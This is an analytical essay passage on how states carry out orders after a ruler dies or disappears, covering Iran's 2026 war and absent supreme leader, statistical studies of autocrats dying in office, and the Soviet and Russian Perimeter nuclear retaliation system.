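In the first two days of the war, Iranian drones struck the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. On 1 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera, "What happened in Oman was not our choice" (quoted in Arab Times, *Iran's military units are acting independently*, 2026). He said Iran's military units were now independent and "somehow isolated", and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance.

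If this is true, the units were carrying out standing orders after at least some of the people with the power to change them had died. Araghchi did not say who had written the instructions or what they contained. A general order to strike back across the Gulf might easily have made no exception for Oman, especially if the people who wrote it expected to be alive to make one. To prevent the mistake, someone in Tehran would have had to learn what a unit was about to do, get a message to it before the launch and convince it that the message was genuine.

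Connell had warned some sixteen years earlier that decentralising command "could have unintended consequences in terms of escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf". He was mainly worried about misunderstandings between Iranian and American forces, but the attack on Oman fits his warning if Araghchi's account is right.

Arab Times points out that Araghchi's words could also serve as an excuse, and as a way to calm Gulf governments that were furious about the attacks. There are good reasons to suspect this. In the same interview, he said that Tehran had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, so the government had at least tried to send them a message. The same day, he boasted on X that "Decentralized Mosaic Defense enables us to decide when—and how—war will end," but a government that cannot control who its forces attack would find it hard to decide how a war ends.

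The attacks on the Gulf were also too large to be the work of a few stray units. By 1 March the United Arab Emirates alone had reported intercepting 541 drones and 165 ballistic missiles, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Sascha Bruchmann, a military analyst, told RFE/RL that Iran's barrages implied a command system that still worked. A month later, another analyst, Robert Tollast, told the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders knew what to do without orders but still needed some kind of command network. He suggested they might be using field telephones or messengers.

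The Institute for the Study of War, however, found signs of disorder. Iran launched at least 20 barrages at Israel on 28 February but only about four over the following day. The attacks were poorly timed if they were meant to overwhelm Israel's defences. Unnamed sources told anti-regime media that the chain of command had trouble passing on orders and that some commanders and soldiers had stopped coming to their bases for fear of airstrikes. Damage to missile launchers could explain part of the decline in barrages, but not the reported absences.

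Both readings are probably partly true. Iran had strong military reasons to attack Gulf states that hosted American forces, and the advance instructions probably told units to do so. Oman is the most likely case of a genuine mistake, since Iran had an interest in keeping its mediator. Araghchi's statement is the clearest claim by any government in 2026 that its forces were following orders it could no longer correct. But he had an obvious motive to make it, and outsiders cannot check it without seeing the instructions.

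### The order to stop

Iran had a legal procedure for replacing Khamenei. A council of three took over his responsibilities until the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, could choose a new leader. The council's members were Masoud Pezeshkian, the president; Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, the head of the judiciary; and Ali Reza Arafi, a cleric close to Khamenei. The council had reportedly met twice by the end of 1 March.

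On Friday 6 March it ordered the armed forces to stop attacking neighbouring countries unless an attack on Iran came from their territory, Pezeshkian said in a broadcast quoted in Pajhwok's *Iran to halt attacks on neighbours unless provoked* (2026). He announced the order the next day and apologised to the neighbours. *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026) reports his explanation that the forces had been operating under a kind of "fire at will" authority after losing their commanders.

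The attacks did not stop at once. Hours before the president's apology, missiles and drones had disrupted flights at Dubai's airport and targeted a large Saudi oil facility. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) described this as a sign that the political leaders did not fully control the armed forces, and reported that the Guards seemed to be choosing their own targets. An armed forces spokesman then added to the confusion by saying that Iran had hit only countries that had helped America.

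The order may not have reached every unit. The Guards may instead have received it and ignored it, because they had taken orders from Khamenei and did not think a president could replace him. Or the council may never have meant to stop most of the attacks, since the exception for countries that helped the enemy could cover almost any target in the Gulf. The second explanation resembles Hart's story of Rex II. The council had a legal right to give orders, but the Guards' habit of obeying Khamenei did not automatically extend to it.

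A human commander with no working line to Tehran might still see the president on television, decide that the message was genuine and hold his fire. Some soldiers had reportedly already stopped turning up. An AI system that accepted changes only from Khamenei, after checking his face and voice, would not have responded to the broadcast and would have kept firing until it ran out of missiles.

The Assembly of Experts chose Mojtaba Khamenei on 8 March, which gave the Guards a supreme leader to obey again. Ten days later, Araghchi told Al Jazeera that the system had "immediately provided a replacement" (Dawn, 2026), a slight exaggeration, since it took eight days. The United States and Israel bombed Iran intensively until a ceasefire on 8 April, according to NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*, and Trump later extended the truce. Iran's government could hardly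 have kept the truce if it had still been unable to restrain its missile crews, so by April it probably had enough control to stop most of the firing. Nobody outside Iran can say on which day it regained that control.

By the three tests, this case only slightly resembles the invented country. Living people could revise the orders in principle, and each commander could refuse to carry them out. But for the first week of the war, and possibly longer, the centre may have had no reliable way to change the orders everywhere in time. Everyone knew that Khamenei was dead, including those carrying out the orders. The instructions apparently covered retaliation, but a unit could not learn from them whether Oman was still a useful friend, and nobody could have written the president's apology in advance. Meanwhile, living officials ran the rest of the state. The police set up checkpoints in Tehran,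 and the government kept almost the whole country off the internet.

Nuclear states have made similar arrangements, called pre-delegation, for weapons that would do far more damage before anyone could correct a mistake.

### A leader known from written messages

Mojtaba Khamenei was 56 and had never held a government post. He had helped to run his father's office and had close ties to the Guards, who backed his appointment. The strike that killed his father also wounded him, but reports disagree on how badly. A source told CNN that he had a fractured foot, a bruised eye and minor cuts to the face. A hospital source cited in IBTimes UK's *Is Iran's Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei Dead, Disabled, or Hiding?* (2026) said he was in an underground intensive care unit and had lost the use of one arm. Senior Iranian sources told Reuters that his face was disfigured but he was making decisions.

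A television newsreader read Mojtaba Khamenei's first statement over a still picture. By early June, Khamenei had issued about a dozen written messages. *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP profile published by Space War, describes them as repeating his father's confrontational ideology. He may share his father's views, but an aide could also write such messages without consulting him.

Iran's new supreme leader did not attend his father's funeral in July, and the main ceremonies did not include even a written message from him, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026). On 24 August Iranian media released footage of him at a meeting, but it was undated and came from before he took office. Four days later, Hafezi and McDowall wrote in *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential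 war* (2026) that Iranians had still neither seen nor heard him.

Fear of assassination could explain much of the new supreme leader's absence from public view. Israel had killed his father and had indicated that any new supreme leader would be a target, and a photograph or recording might help it find him. His injuries could also explain his absence, since a supreme leader represents the authority of the state and may not want to look weak in public.

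Institutions have given him more authority despite his absence. On 2 December 2026 the Society of Seminary Teachers of Qom, an influential clerical body, declared him a *marja*, a senior religious authority whose rulings Shiites may choose to follow. *Unseen for nine months*, a Gulf News report by Stephen N R (2026), notes that the same body did this for his father in 1994, five years after his father became supreme leader, whereas the son had been leader for less than nine months. The clerics cited his studies, more than 25 years of teaching and selection as leader, none of which is evidence about his present condition. Four days later, Iran published a list of 41 prominent seminary figures who recognised his new status, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Десятки шиитских богословов признали Моджтабу Хаменеи высшим духовным авторитетом* (2026).

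### Who decides in Tehran

Iranian officials maintain that the leader is in charge. Pezeshkian said in May that he had met the leader, whose condition was improving. In July he told a group of industrialists that he had "greater access to our beloved leader". But in early August he said on state television that communication with the leader was "very difficult", although he also called him a great source of strength (The National's *Communication with Iranian supreme leader 'very difficult', Pezeshkian says* (2026)).

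The remark does not show that the leader is incapable, since communication would be difficult even for a healthy leader who was hiding from Israel and received papers only by courier. The National's *Supreme leader with no supreme power* (2026) repeats a more dramatic story from Iran International, an outlet opposed to the regime. In this account, guards took President Pezeshkian to a secret place in Tehran and gave him a few minutes in a dark car beside a man he could not see. He later asked whether the voice he had heard was the leader's. The National could not confirm the story. If it is true, Pezeshkian had to identify the leader by voice and could not do so with any confidence.

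Some evidence from outside Iran suggests that Mojtaba does make decisions. Stephen N R reported in June, in *Iran's invisible leader*, that American officials thought he was shaping Iran's future. The officials had access to intelligence, but they also wanted to believe they were negotiating with someone who could make a deal. Reuters had earlier cited unnamed sources who said Mojtaba joined meetings by audio link.

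Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group took a middle view in Salem's April CNN report, *Iran's new supreme leader is nowhere to be seen*. Vaez thought that Mojtaba was not well enough to direct the negotiations with Washington in detail, but that officials obtained his final approval for the main decisions. He also thought officials had reason to mention Mojtaba's involvement so often, because his name protected them from hardliners who regarded any compromise as surrender. They could also attribute views to Mojtaba that he did not hold, because "there's no countering from a man who is missing in action".

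Other analysts think the Guards make the decisions. RFE/RL's *The Islamic Republic 3.0* describes a group of senior officials who effectively run the country, with the Guards as the decisive force. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute cited by The National, said three men managed daily business in July: Ghalibaf, Guards commander Ahmad Vahidi, and Mohammad Baqer Zolqadr, then head of the security council. In September a New York Times report, summarised in i24NEWS's *Iran’s unseen Supreme Leader fuels doubts as hard-liners expand influence* (2026), described continuing doubts about who was directing Iran while hardliners gained power.

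*6 months in, Iran's leaders are defying the U.S* (Keath and Rising, 2026) reports that Mojtaba's office issued decrees in his name on 11 and 12 August announcing a new senior leadership. Mohsen Rezaei, who had led the Guards for much of the 1980s and 1990s, became head of the security council. Hossein Taeb, a former intelligence chief, took command of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, and Vahidi was confirmed in his post. Rezaei and Taeb are long-standing personal allies of Mojtaba, so he may well have picked them himself. But both are also veterans of the Guards, and the Guards could have chosen the same people without him.

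The government's slowness is equally ambiguous. A source close to the talks told The National in August that Iran's negotiators could not easily agree among themselves and seemed to need approval from several different bodies. This might happen if nobody at the top could settle disputes, or if a capable leader could answer questions only by messenger.

Mojtaba may govern, approve what others have decided, or merely lend them his name. In each case, living people are governing Iran. They agreed to a ceasefire in June, fought again when it broke down, and appointed new heads of the security council and the militia. No order from February could have covered these events in any detail, and whoever made these new decisions also had the power to revise earlier orders.

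The second test, whether anyone knows the ruler is gone, may not apply, because Iran's leader may not be gone. Even if he is incapacitated, the few people who control access to him presumably know. Like the cases of Wilson and Bouteflika, this one therefore shows how long a state can function while the public cannot tell whether its leader is making decisions. Nine months is longer than most concealments of a ruler's death, though it is not clear that anything is being concealed here.

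### The part AI played

AI's documented role in Mojtaba's absence is small. Salem reports that the regime used AI-generated videos to show him delivering messages. The videos seem to have helped the government little, since they fuelled speculation that he was incapacitated or abroad. They may also have given the public reason to doubt any real recording of him.

The videos imitated his presence, as courtiers once did with closed carriages and messages in an absent man's name. None of the reporting describes AI choosing his policies, drafting his decrees or carrying out his orders, and none describes the isolated military units of March as AI systems. Araghchi was talking about soldiers who had received general instructions from other people. Iran's use of surveillance technology against its citizens is a separate matter.

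If anything, Iran's leaders have moved away from using computers to communicate with one another. By August, they were limiting their internet use for fear of American and Israeli spying, and foreign mediators had to fly to Tehran with paper notes. Israel had also reportedly taken over surveillance cameras in the capital. An AI apparatus like the one in the invented case would need constant access to messages, payments and police systems. It could keep a ruler's orders in force while he hid from a skilled foreign intelligence service, but it might also help that service find him or issue its own orders through the apparatus.

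## Statistical studies of rulers who die in office

Most autocracies outlive a ruler who dies in power, as the Islamic Republic outlived Ali Khamenei. Political scientists and economists have measured how often this happens by counting all such deaths, including the many little-known ones that nobody hid.

The studies' figures concern two kinds of survival. A regime survives if the same group stays in power under much the same rules, while a ruler's programme survives if the government keeps doing what he wanted, such as fighting a war or censoring a movement. A regime can last for decades after its officials have dropped the dead ruler's programme.

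### How often the regime survives

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) examines autocrats who have died in office since the Second World War. Their summary for Good Authority (2016) covers all 79 who died of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 and compares them with autocrats who left power in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
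|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the ruler left | 6% | 32% |

About ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year. New autocracies replaced roughly seven of them, and democracies replaced about three.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the officials a ruler leaves behind. A coup or revolt happens because soldiers, officials or the public have turned against him. But when he dies of natural causes, most of the officials around him had chosen to support him and could lose their privileges in a fight over the succession, so they have good reason to agree on a successor quickly. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the prime minister took over, although the constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to do so. The political system was intact two months later.

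Highly personalised dictatorships, where one man holds most of the power and there is no strong party or military, collapsed after 22% of rulers' deaths in office, compared with 6% for dictatorships with stronger institutions.

The comparison with other exits does not show that a natural death protects a regime, because a revolt often removes the ruler and the regime together. Rulers who died in office had also governed for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the rest, which suggests that their regimes were already unusually durable. The exact survival rate is also a little uncertain. An earlier essay by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, put it at 92% without specifying how long a regime had to last to count as surviving.

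### Whether the programme survives

By this measure, little changed when Stalin died in 1953 or when Mao died in 1976. The Communist Party governed the Soviet Union until 1991 and still governs China. But the economist Bryan Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that Stalin's successors killed far fewer of their own citizens, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy.

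Mao had named Hua Guofeng as his successor. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), the historian Joseph Torigian argues that the party largely agreed on the need for drastic change to save the revolution, and that Hua shared this view. He disputes the long-standing account that Hua opposed reform and Deng had to defeat him to bring it about. If Torigian is right, neither the survival of Mao's regime nor the succession of his chosen heir protected his programme.

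Bashar al-Assad inherited power in Syria from his father in 2000 and began to release political prisoners and widen press freedom. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's earlier essay, influential figures from his father's regime blocked many of these changes. As in Portugal, where the colonial war continued after Salazar, living people kept the old policies going.

Three countries are too few to show what usually happens. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) looked for a general pattern in economic growth. They started from 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 77 died in office from illness or accident. Growth data were good enough to use 57 of these deaths. The timing of such deaths is close to random and so doesn't depend on the state of the economy. Voters and plotters, however, often remove a leader because the economy is failing, and a recovery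 afterwards may have little to do with the successor.

For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth jumps around in any country, so some change is to be expected. They therefore asked whether the changes around deaths were larger than the country's usual fluctuations would produce. Their main statistic, J, is roughly

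J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

Here T is the number of years in each period, σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth, and ρ measures how alike successive leaders are. θ is the effect on growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. If leaders make no difference, θ is zero and J should be about 1. Jones and Olken found a J of 1.312. With T at five years, σ at 6 percentage points and ρ at zero, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, a large effect for one person. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 6% of the time by one test and 2% by another.

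The deaths of the 29 autocrats had an estimated effect of 2.1 points a year, while the deaths of the 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among the autocrats, the changes were very clear in the nine cases where the country had no political parties, and undetectable in the 15 where it had them. These groups are small, but the pattern is plausible, because party colleagues can restrain a ruler while he lives and continue much the same policies after he dies.

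After a ruler's death, growth rose sharply in some countries and fell in others, and the average change was almost zero. In China, one of the dramatic cases, growth was 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. (Stalin is not in the sample.) Inflation also changed after autocrats died, which is more direct evidence of a change in policy. The evidence on government spending and trade was weak or mixed, and Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict.

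Economic growth is an imperfect measure of whether officials still follow a dead ruler's wishes. A successor might raise growth by running the same programme more competently, or abandon censorship without affecting the economy. If others were already governing for a ruler during a long illness, some of the change came before his death, and comparing growth before and after he died would understate it. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, says the result shows that leaders matter in general but reveals little about any particular leader. The Chinese figures alone therefore cannot prove that Mao's death caused the boom.

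Repression is closer to the invented ruler's three orders. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. It found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially if he had ruled for at least twenty years and had concentrated power in himself. This is the best statistical sign that programmes fade faster than regimes. But the finding covers every kind of exit, including revolts, and the article does not state how much repression eases. Repression also tends to increase towards the end of a long reign, most of all when the ruler goes on to die in office, so part of the easing may be a return to its level before his last years.

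### When someone kills the ruler

A killing gives the inner circle less time to prepare than an illness does. Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2007; final version 2009) covers 298 reported attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. It concentrates on the 251 in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb. The leader died in 59 cases.

"Hit or Miss?", a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares assassinations of leaders with failed attempts. Attempts are more common in troubled countries, but once a bomb has gone off, whether it kills its target is largely a matter of luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. Bad weather had stopped him from flying, so he left to catch a train.

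After an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy within about a year than after a failed attempt. After ten years the difference was 19 points, but by twenty years it had shrunk considerably. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. There was also weak evidence that a leader's death shortened intense wars and made smaller ones worse.

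These numbers measure the gap between successful and failed assassination attempts, and part of that gap could arise because autocrats who survive an attack crack down on their opponents. Jones and Olken tried to separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the crackdowns. They attributed most of the gap to the deaths, though they regard that analysis as more speculative. They also report that natural deaths of autocrats change institutions much less, and only in the most extreme autocracies, which fits the high rates of regime survival that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found.

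### Rules for choosing a successor

A ruler can try to influence what happens after his death by settling the succession in advance. A named heir may want him dead, but Frantz and Stein (2017) argue in *Countering Coups* that institutionalised succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts. An ambitious minister who expects to get his turn has less reason to seize power early and is harder for plotters to recruit.

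In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) argues that a good succession rule must let the incumbent leave without first losing power in a coup and ensure that the chosen successor has enough power of his own to take over. She thinks constitutional rules help with both. In *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, she used data on autocratic successions from 1946 to 2015 and found that hereditary succession is very rare in modern dictatorships and that having a ruling party is a weak predictor of a peaceful transfer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz consider parties more important. Both findings can be true, because a regime may survive a violent transfer or collapse some time after a peaceful one.

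It is hard to tell how much effect the succession rules themselves have. A ruler who is already safe from coups can name an heir at less risk, so safety may partly explain the rule rather than result from it. A rule that produces an orderly succession also gives the new ruler the old one's powers, including the power to cancel his orders. A ruler who cares mainly about his programme might therefore gain little from such a rule, just as Mao gained little from choosing Hua.

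### Caplan's Stalin and Sandberg's four years

Caplan argued in his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that succession was the main source of ideological change in Soviet and Chinese communism. If so, a ruler who never died might have prevented much of that change. Caplan put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%, according to the podcast page *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The researcher Anders Sandberg disagrees in the interview.

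Sandberg used data on past rulers to estimate how much ageing affects their time in power. According to his explanation, quoted in the forum discussion *Against immortality?*, he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a sitting ruler's chance of losing power at any moment depends on characteristics such as his age. When he modelled a world in which dictators do not age, they stayed in power for four years longer on average, compared with about twelve years otherwise.

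The increase is small because most dictators lose power before they would die of old age. They face the greatest danger when they are new and have many enemies, and a cure for ageing would not protect them from a coup. If 75 of every 100 dictators still fell to coups, revolts or elections when they would have anyway, and the other 25 each gained 16 years from not ageing, the average gain would be four years.

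Caplan's argument concerns the 25. Colleagues forced out the Soviet leaders Malenkov and Khrushchev, but Stalin and Brezhnev, who ruled longest, died in office. More widely, *After Putin* finds that half of the personalist rulers who were at least 65 and had governed for twenty years or more died in office. Ending ageing would therefore probably give such men much more than four extra years. The average can also hide a few extreme cases, since it would still be four years if 98 dictators gained nothing and two gained 200 years each. A participant in the *Against immortality* discussion similarly objected that even 2% of dictators staying in power for a thousand years would matter enormously, and that the historical data could hardly rule this out.

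The two claims are also about different things, since Sandberg estimated how long rulers would stay in power and Caplan was explaining what changed when they left. Policy can change greatly at the end of each reign even if the average reign gets only slightly longer. Rulers can also be replaced without dying. Khrushchev relaxed repression after Stalin died, and Brezhnev tightened it again after ousting Khrushchev in a palace coup. Such coups would still have been possible if ageing had ended.

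Caplan's and Sandberg's claims can both be right, though neither is certain. Caplan's 80% is a personal judgement about one man, and his historical claim rests on a handful of successions in two countries. Sandberg's average comes from past dictators, who were younger than today's. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. As more of them grow old in office, ageing may end a larger share of their reigns.

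### Every regime in the data had people in it

None of these studies includes a state whose enforcers were machines, so no statistical adjustment can show how such a state would behave when its ruler died. The reasons for the studies' results are a better guide than the results, and several of those reasons would change if machines did the enforcing.

Regimes usually survive because officials want to keep their privileges and can agree on a successor who will protect them. In the invented country, the apparatus pays the officers every month whether or not anyone succeeds the ruler, which makes agreement less urgent. But if one person could gain control of the apparatus, he would no longer need the others, so they might fight harder to stop him. The 6% coup rate could therefore be too high or too low for such a country.

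A dead ruler's programmes usually change because his successor can change them. Jones and Olken found the clearest effects in autocracies without parties, where policy depended most on one man. A ruler who commands an AI apparatus alone has concentrated power even further, so their results would predict a large change when he dies. But if the apparatus rejects everyone else's orders, policy may never change, even if everyone in the palace wants it to.

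Repression has also depended on people willing to take part. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that long-serving autocrats who died in office generally had elites who agreed on using force. Karimov, for example, relied on security services that were prepared to carry out his orders against protesters in Andijan in 2005. Automated police could carry out such orders without that agreement, before or after the ruler's death.

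Datasets of rulers might misrecord a country that has no living ruler. *After Putin* counts whoever actually held power, so it lists Putin as Russia's leader from 2008 to 2012, when Dmitry Medvedev was president. This method works when the real ruler is a living person behind the scenes. A hidden death with no successor would presumably mislead the researchers, as it would historians, and make the regime look unusually stable.

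## Nuclear systems built to act after the leadership is dead

Nuclear states have tried harder than anyone else to ensure that orders are carried out after the leaders who gave them are dead. A country deters a nuclear attack by convincing its enemy that it will strike back, but the enemy might hope to prevent this by killing every leader with the authority to order a launch. One remedy is a fail-deadly system, which is designed to strike when its operators lose contact with their commanders. The best-known example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, which Russia still operates.

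### How Perimeter works

Perimeter is a backup for Russia's tightly controlled nuclear command system. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, explains that three people have "nuclear briefcases": the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, which directs the armed forces. The missile forces need a code from at least two of them before they can fire. This makes it hard for one person to start a nuclear war, but a strike that killed all three might leave Russia unable to respond.

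The American researcher Bruce Blair revealed the backup system to the public in a newspaper article. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described a chain that runs roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which the General Staff normally withholds from lower ranks. The station can then act alone.
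2. Electronic devices at the station check for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If they detect both, the equipment forms a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Command rockets at those sites, which carry radio transmitters, record the order and launch themselves. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
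5. The nuclear missiles that receive it fire without any help from their crews, who may be dead.

The system checks for a loss of contact with the General Staff as well as for explosions. If the sensors report an explosion but the line to the General Staff still works, the system shuts down after a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack, because someone who could order a launch is presumably still alive. This account comes from Thompson (2009), *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article based partly on interviews with one of the system's developers.

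According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book edited by the Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig, the supreme commander must also have given advance authorisation for a launch without him, probably early in the conflict, when he put his forces on full alert. The accounts therefore differ on whether the political leader or the General Staff arms the system, but agree that a living person has to do it.

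That requirement makes Perimeter less useful when a leader is ill. The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about this, since three of its leaders died in office between 1982 and 1985. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Leonid Brezhnev became largely inactive after a massive stroke in 1976, and that the missile industry came to make decisions about strategic weapons. Perimeter would not have responded to a surprise attack if the leader had been unconscious and nobody else had armed it.

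### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like a routine test, but Blair later learned that the Soviet military had been trying out the whole chain.

The General Staff sent the fail-deadly message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station transmitted a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to one of them, an SS-18, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

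The test is good evidence that the relay worked. It cannot show whether a person or a machine would have given the final order in a war, because the Americans observed only what happened after the order was given.

### Who makes the last decision

Blair wrote that the system was totally automated except for a small team that had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel, instead told Thompson and the journalist David Hoffman that duty officers in a protected bunker would make the last decision. If there were explosions and all communications were broken, he told Thompson, the people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch."

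Yarynich knew Perimeter more directly than Blair did. According to Hoffman's obituary of him, reprinted in West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich visited the system's spherical concrete bunkers in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the military assigned him to perfect the system, which was in trouble. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, never worked on Perimeter. He relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed important details.

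The two accounts are not independent, however. According to the obituary, Yarynich was one of Blair's sources and gave him key details in the early 1990s. The chapter in Podvig's book also says that only a human order can launch the command rockets, but its notes list Blair and Yarynich as two of its main sources. Several books that make the same claim may therefore all be relying on these two men.

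They may have been describing the same room. An officer who has to turn a key before the order can go out can still refuse, though his superiors may regard the step as a mechanical procedure. Blair himself later described the system as "semi-automatic".

Other officials gave conflicting answers in interviews for a 1995 study by BDM, a Pentagon contractor. Andrian Danilevich, a general who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger but found it "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing it. Several others, including Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that the military had deployed an automatic trigger, to be switched on only in a crisis. But Viktor Surikov, a former senior figure at a missile research institute, said that the high command had rejected the automatic design on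 Korobushin's advice.

These men were recalling a secret programme years later, and each may have known only part of it. Some of the disagreement may also be about words, since sensors could automatically alert the bunker without being able to launch anything. On balance, the evidence suggests that the 1980s system left the launch decision to a human. Yarynich had seen the bunkers, Danilevich and Surikov agree with him that full automation was rejected, and Blair also describes people as part of the system.

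The rejected design was a dead man's switch. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, a leader would have activated the system at the first signs of an attack, and it would have launched the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. It resembled the 30-day renewal in the invented case, except that a missed signal would have started a nuclear strike. The planners worried that someone might try to stop the process and fail.

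### What an officer in the bunker is worth

Leaving the launch decision to people is a safeguard only if they might refuse. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot that draws on Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes three officers with a short checklist. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would naturally launch if the conditions on the list were met. Yarynich was less sure, because the officers might see no point in retaliating when half the globe was already destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

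Soviet commanders had some reason to fear that officers would hesitate to launch. Beudot reports that in exercises with an earlier command system, many officers who received a launch order tried to telephone headquarters to confirm it. Perimeter removed that opportunity by sending the order straight to the missiles. The decision then rested with a few people, who had no headquarters to call, rather than with many crews.

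How much the officers' discretion matters also depends on whether they must all agree to launch. Suppose each of three officers would refuse 20% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must agree, they launch about 51% of the time. If any one of them can launch alone, a launch happens over 99% of the time. In reality they would not decide independently, because they would be sitting in the same bunker, looking at the same instruments and talking to one another.

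### A machine to calm the leaders down

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant partly to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. In December 1983 the United States deployed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and being hit. A leader who saw a warning on radar risked starting a nuclear war over a false alarm if he fired, or dying before he could retaliate if he waited.

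Perimeter made it less risky for a leader to wait after a warning of attack, because he could switch the system on and do nothing else. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and the system would stand down. If it was real, the officers in the bunker could retaliate for him. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists."

This reasoning is sound, though limited, and it helps explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret. Unlike a deterrent, which has to be public, a device that reassures a country's own leaders only has to be known to them. In an interview broadcast by KPBS, Thompson gave two further reasons for the secrecy: the military's general habits and the fear that Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system. He thought Perimeter had made the world safer overall.

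Restraint may not have been the original purpose. Development began in 1974, nine years before the Pershing missiles arrived in Germany, and Blair says the designers wanted to prevent a sudden strike from paralysing the arsenal. The claim that restraint was the purpose also comes from men who helped build the system and would naturally want to think well of it. Yarynich himself told Hoffman that keeping Perimeter secret was "utter stupidity", because it could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it.

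Soviet leaders may not have needed calming. Burr and Savranskaya recount a general's memory that Brezhnev, who had to push a launch button in a 1972 exercise, trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. Perimeter may have appealed to such a leader because somebody else would have to decide whether to launch. Switching it on also created a danger, since a leader would do so in a crisis, when Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was greatest.

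### Perimeter in 2026

Russia has confirmed that Perimeter exists but has revealed little about how it works. The commander of the missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that the system was still on duty. In November 2020, Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today" (The Moscow Times, 2020). Ryabikhin mentions an unconfirmed claim that Perimeter's central component uses artificial intelligence software, but he also says that most of what people know about the system comes from rumours.

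In September 2026 three news organisations published an investigation of a command centre inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises their finding that Russia had greatly expanded and modernised the centre. A report in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) says the journalists used procurement records showing large deliveries of building materials between 2018 and 2024. It quotes a Norwegian military lecturer who connected the work with America's use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

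In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) argues that Russia never switched off the Dead Hand, contrary to some headlines that said it was back. He accepts that Russia has completed a major upgrade of the site but sees no sign that the basic principles of command have changed. He considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal part of having nuclear weapons.

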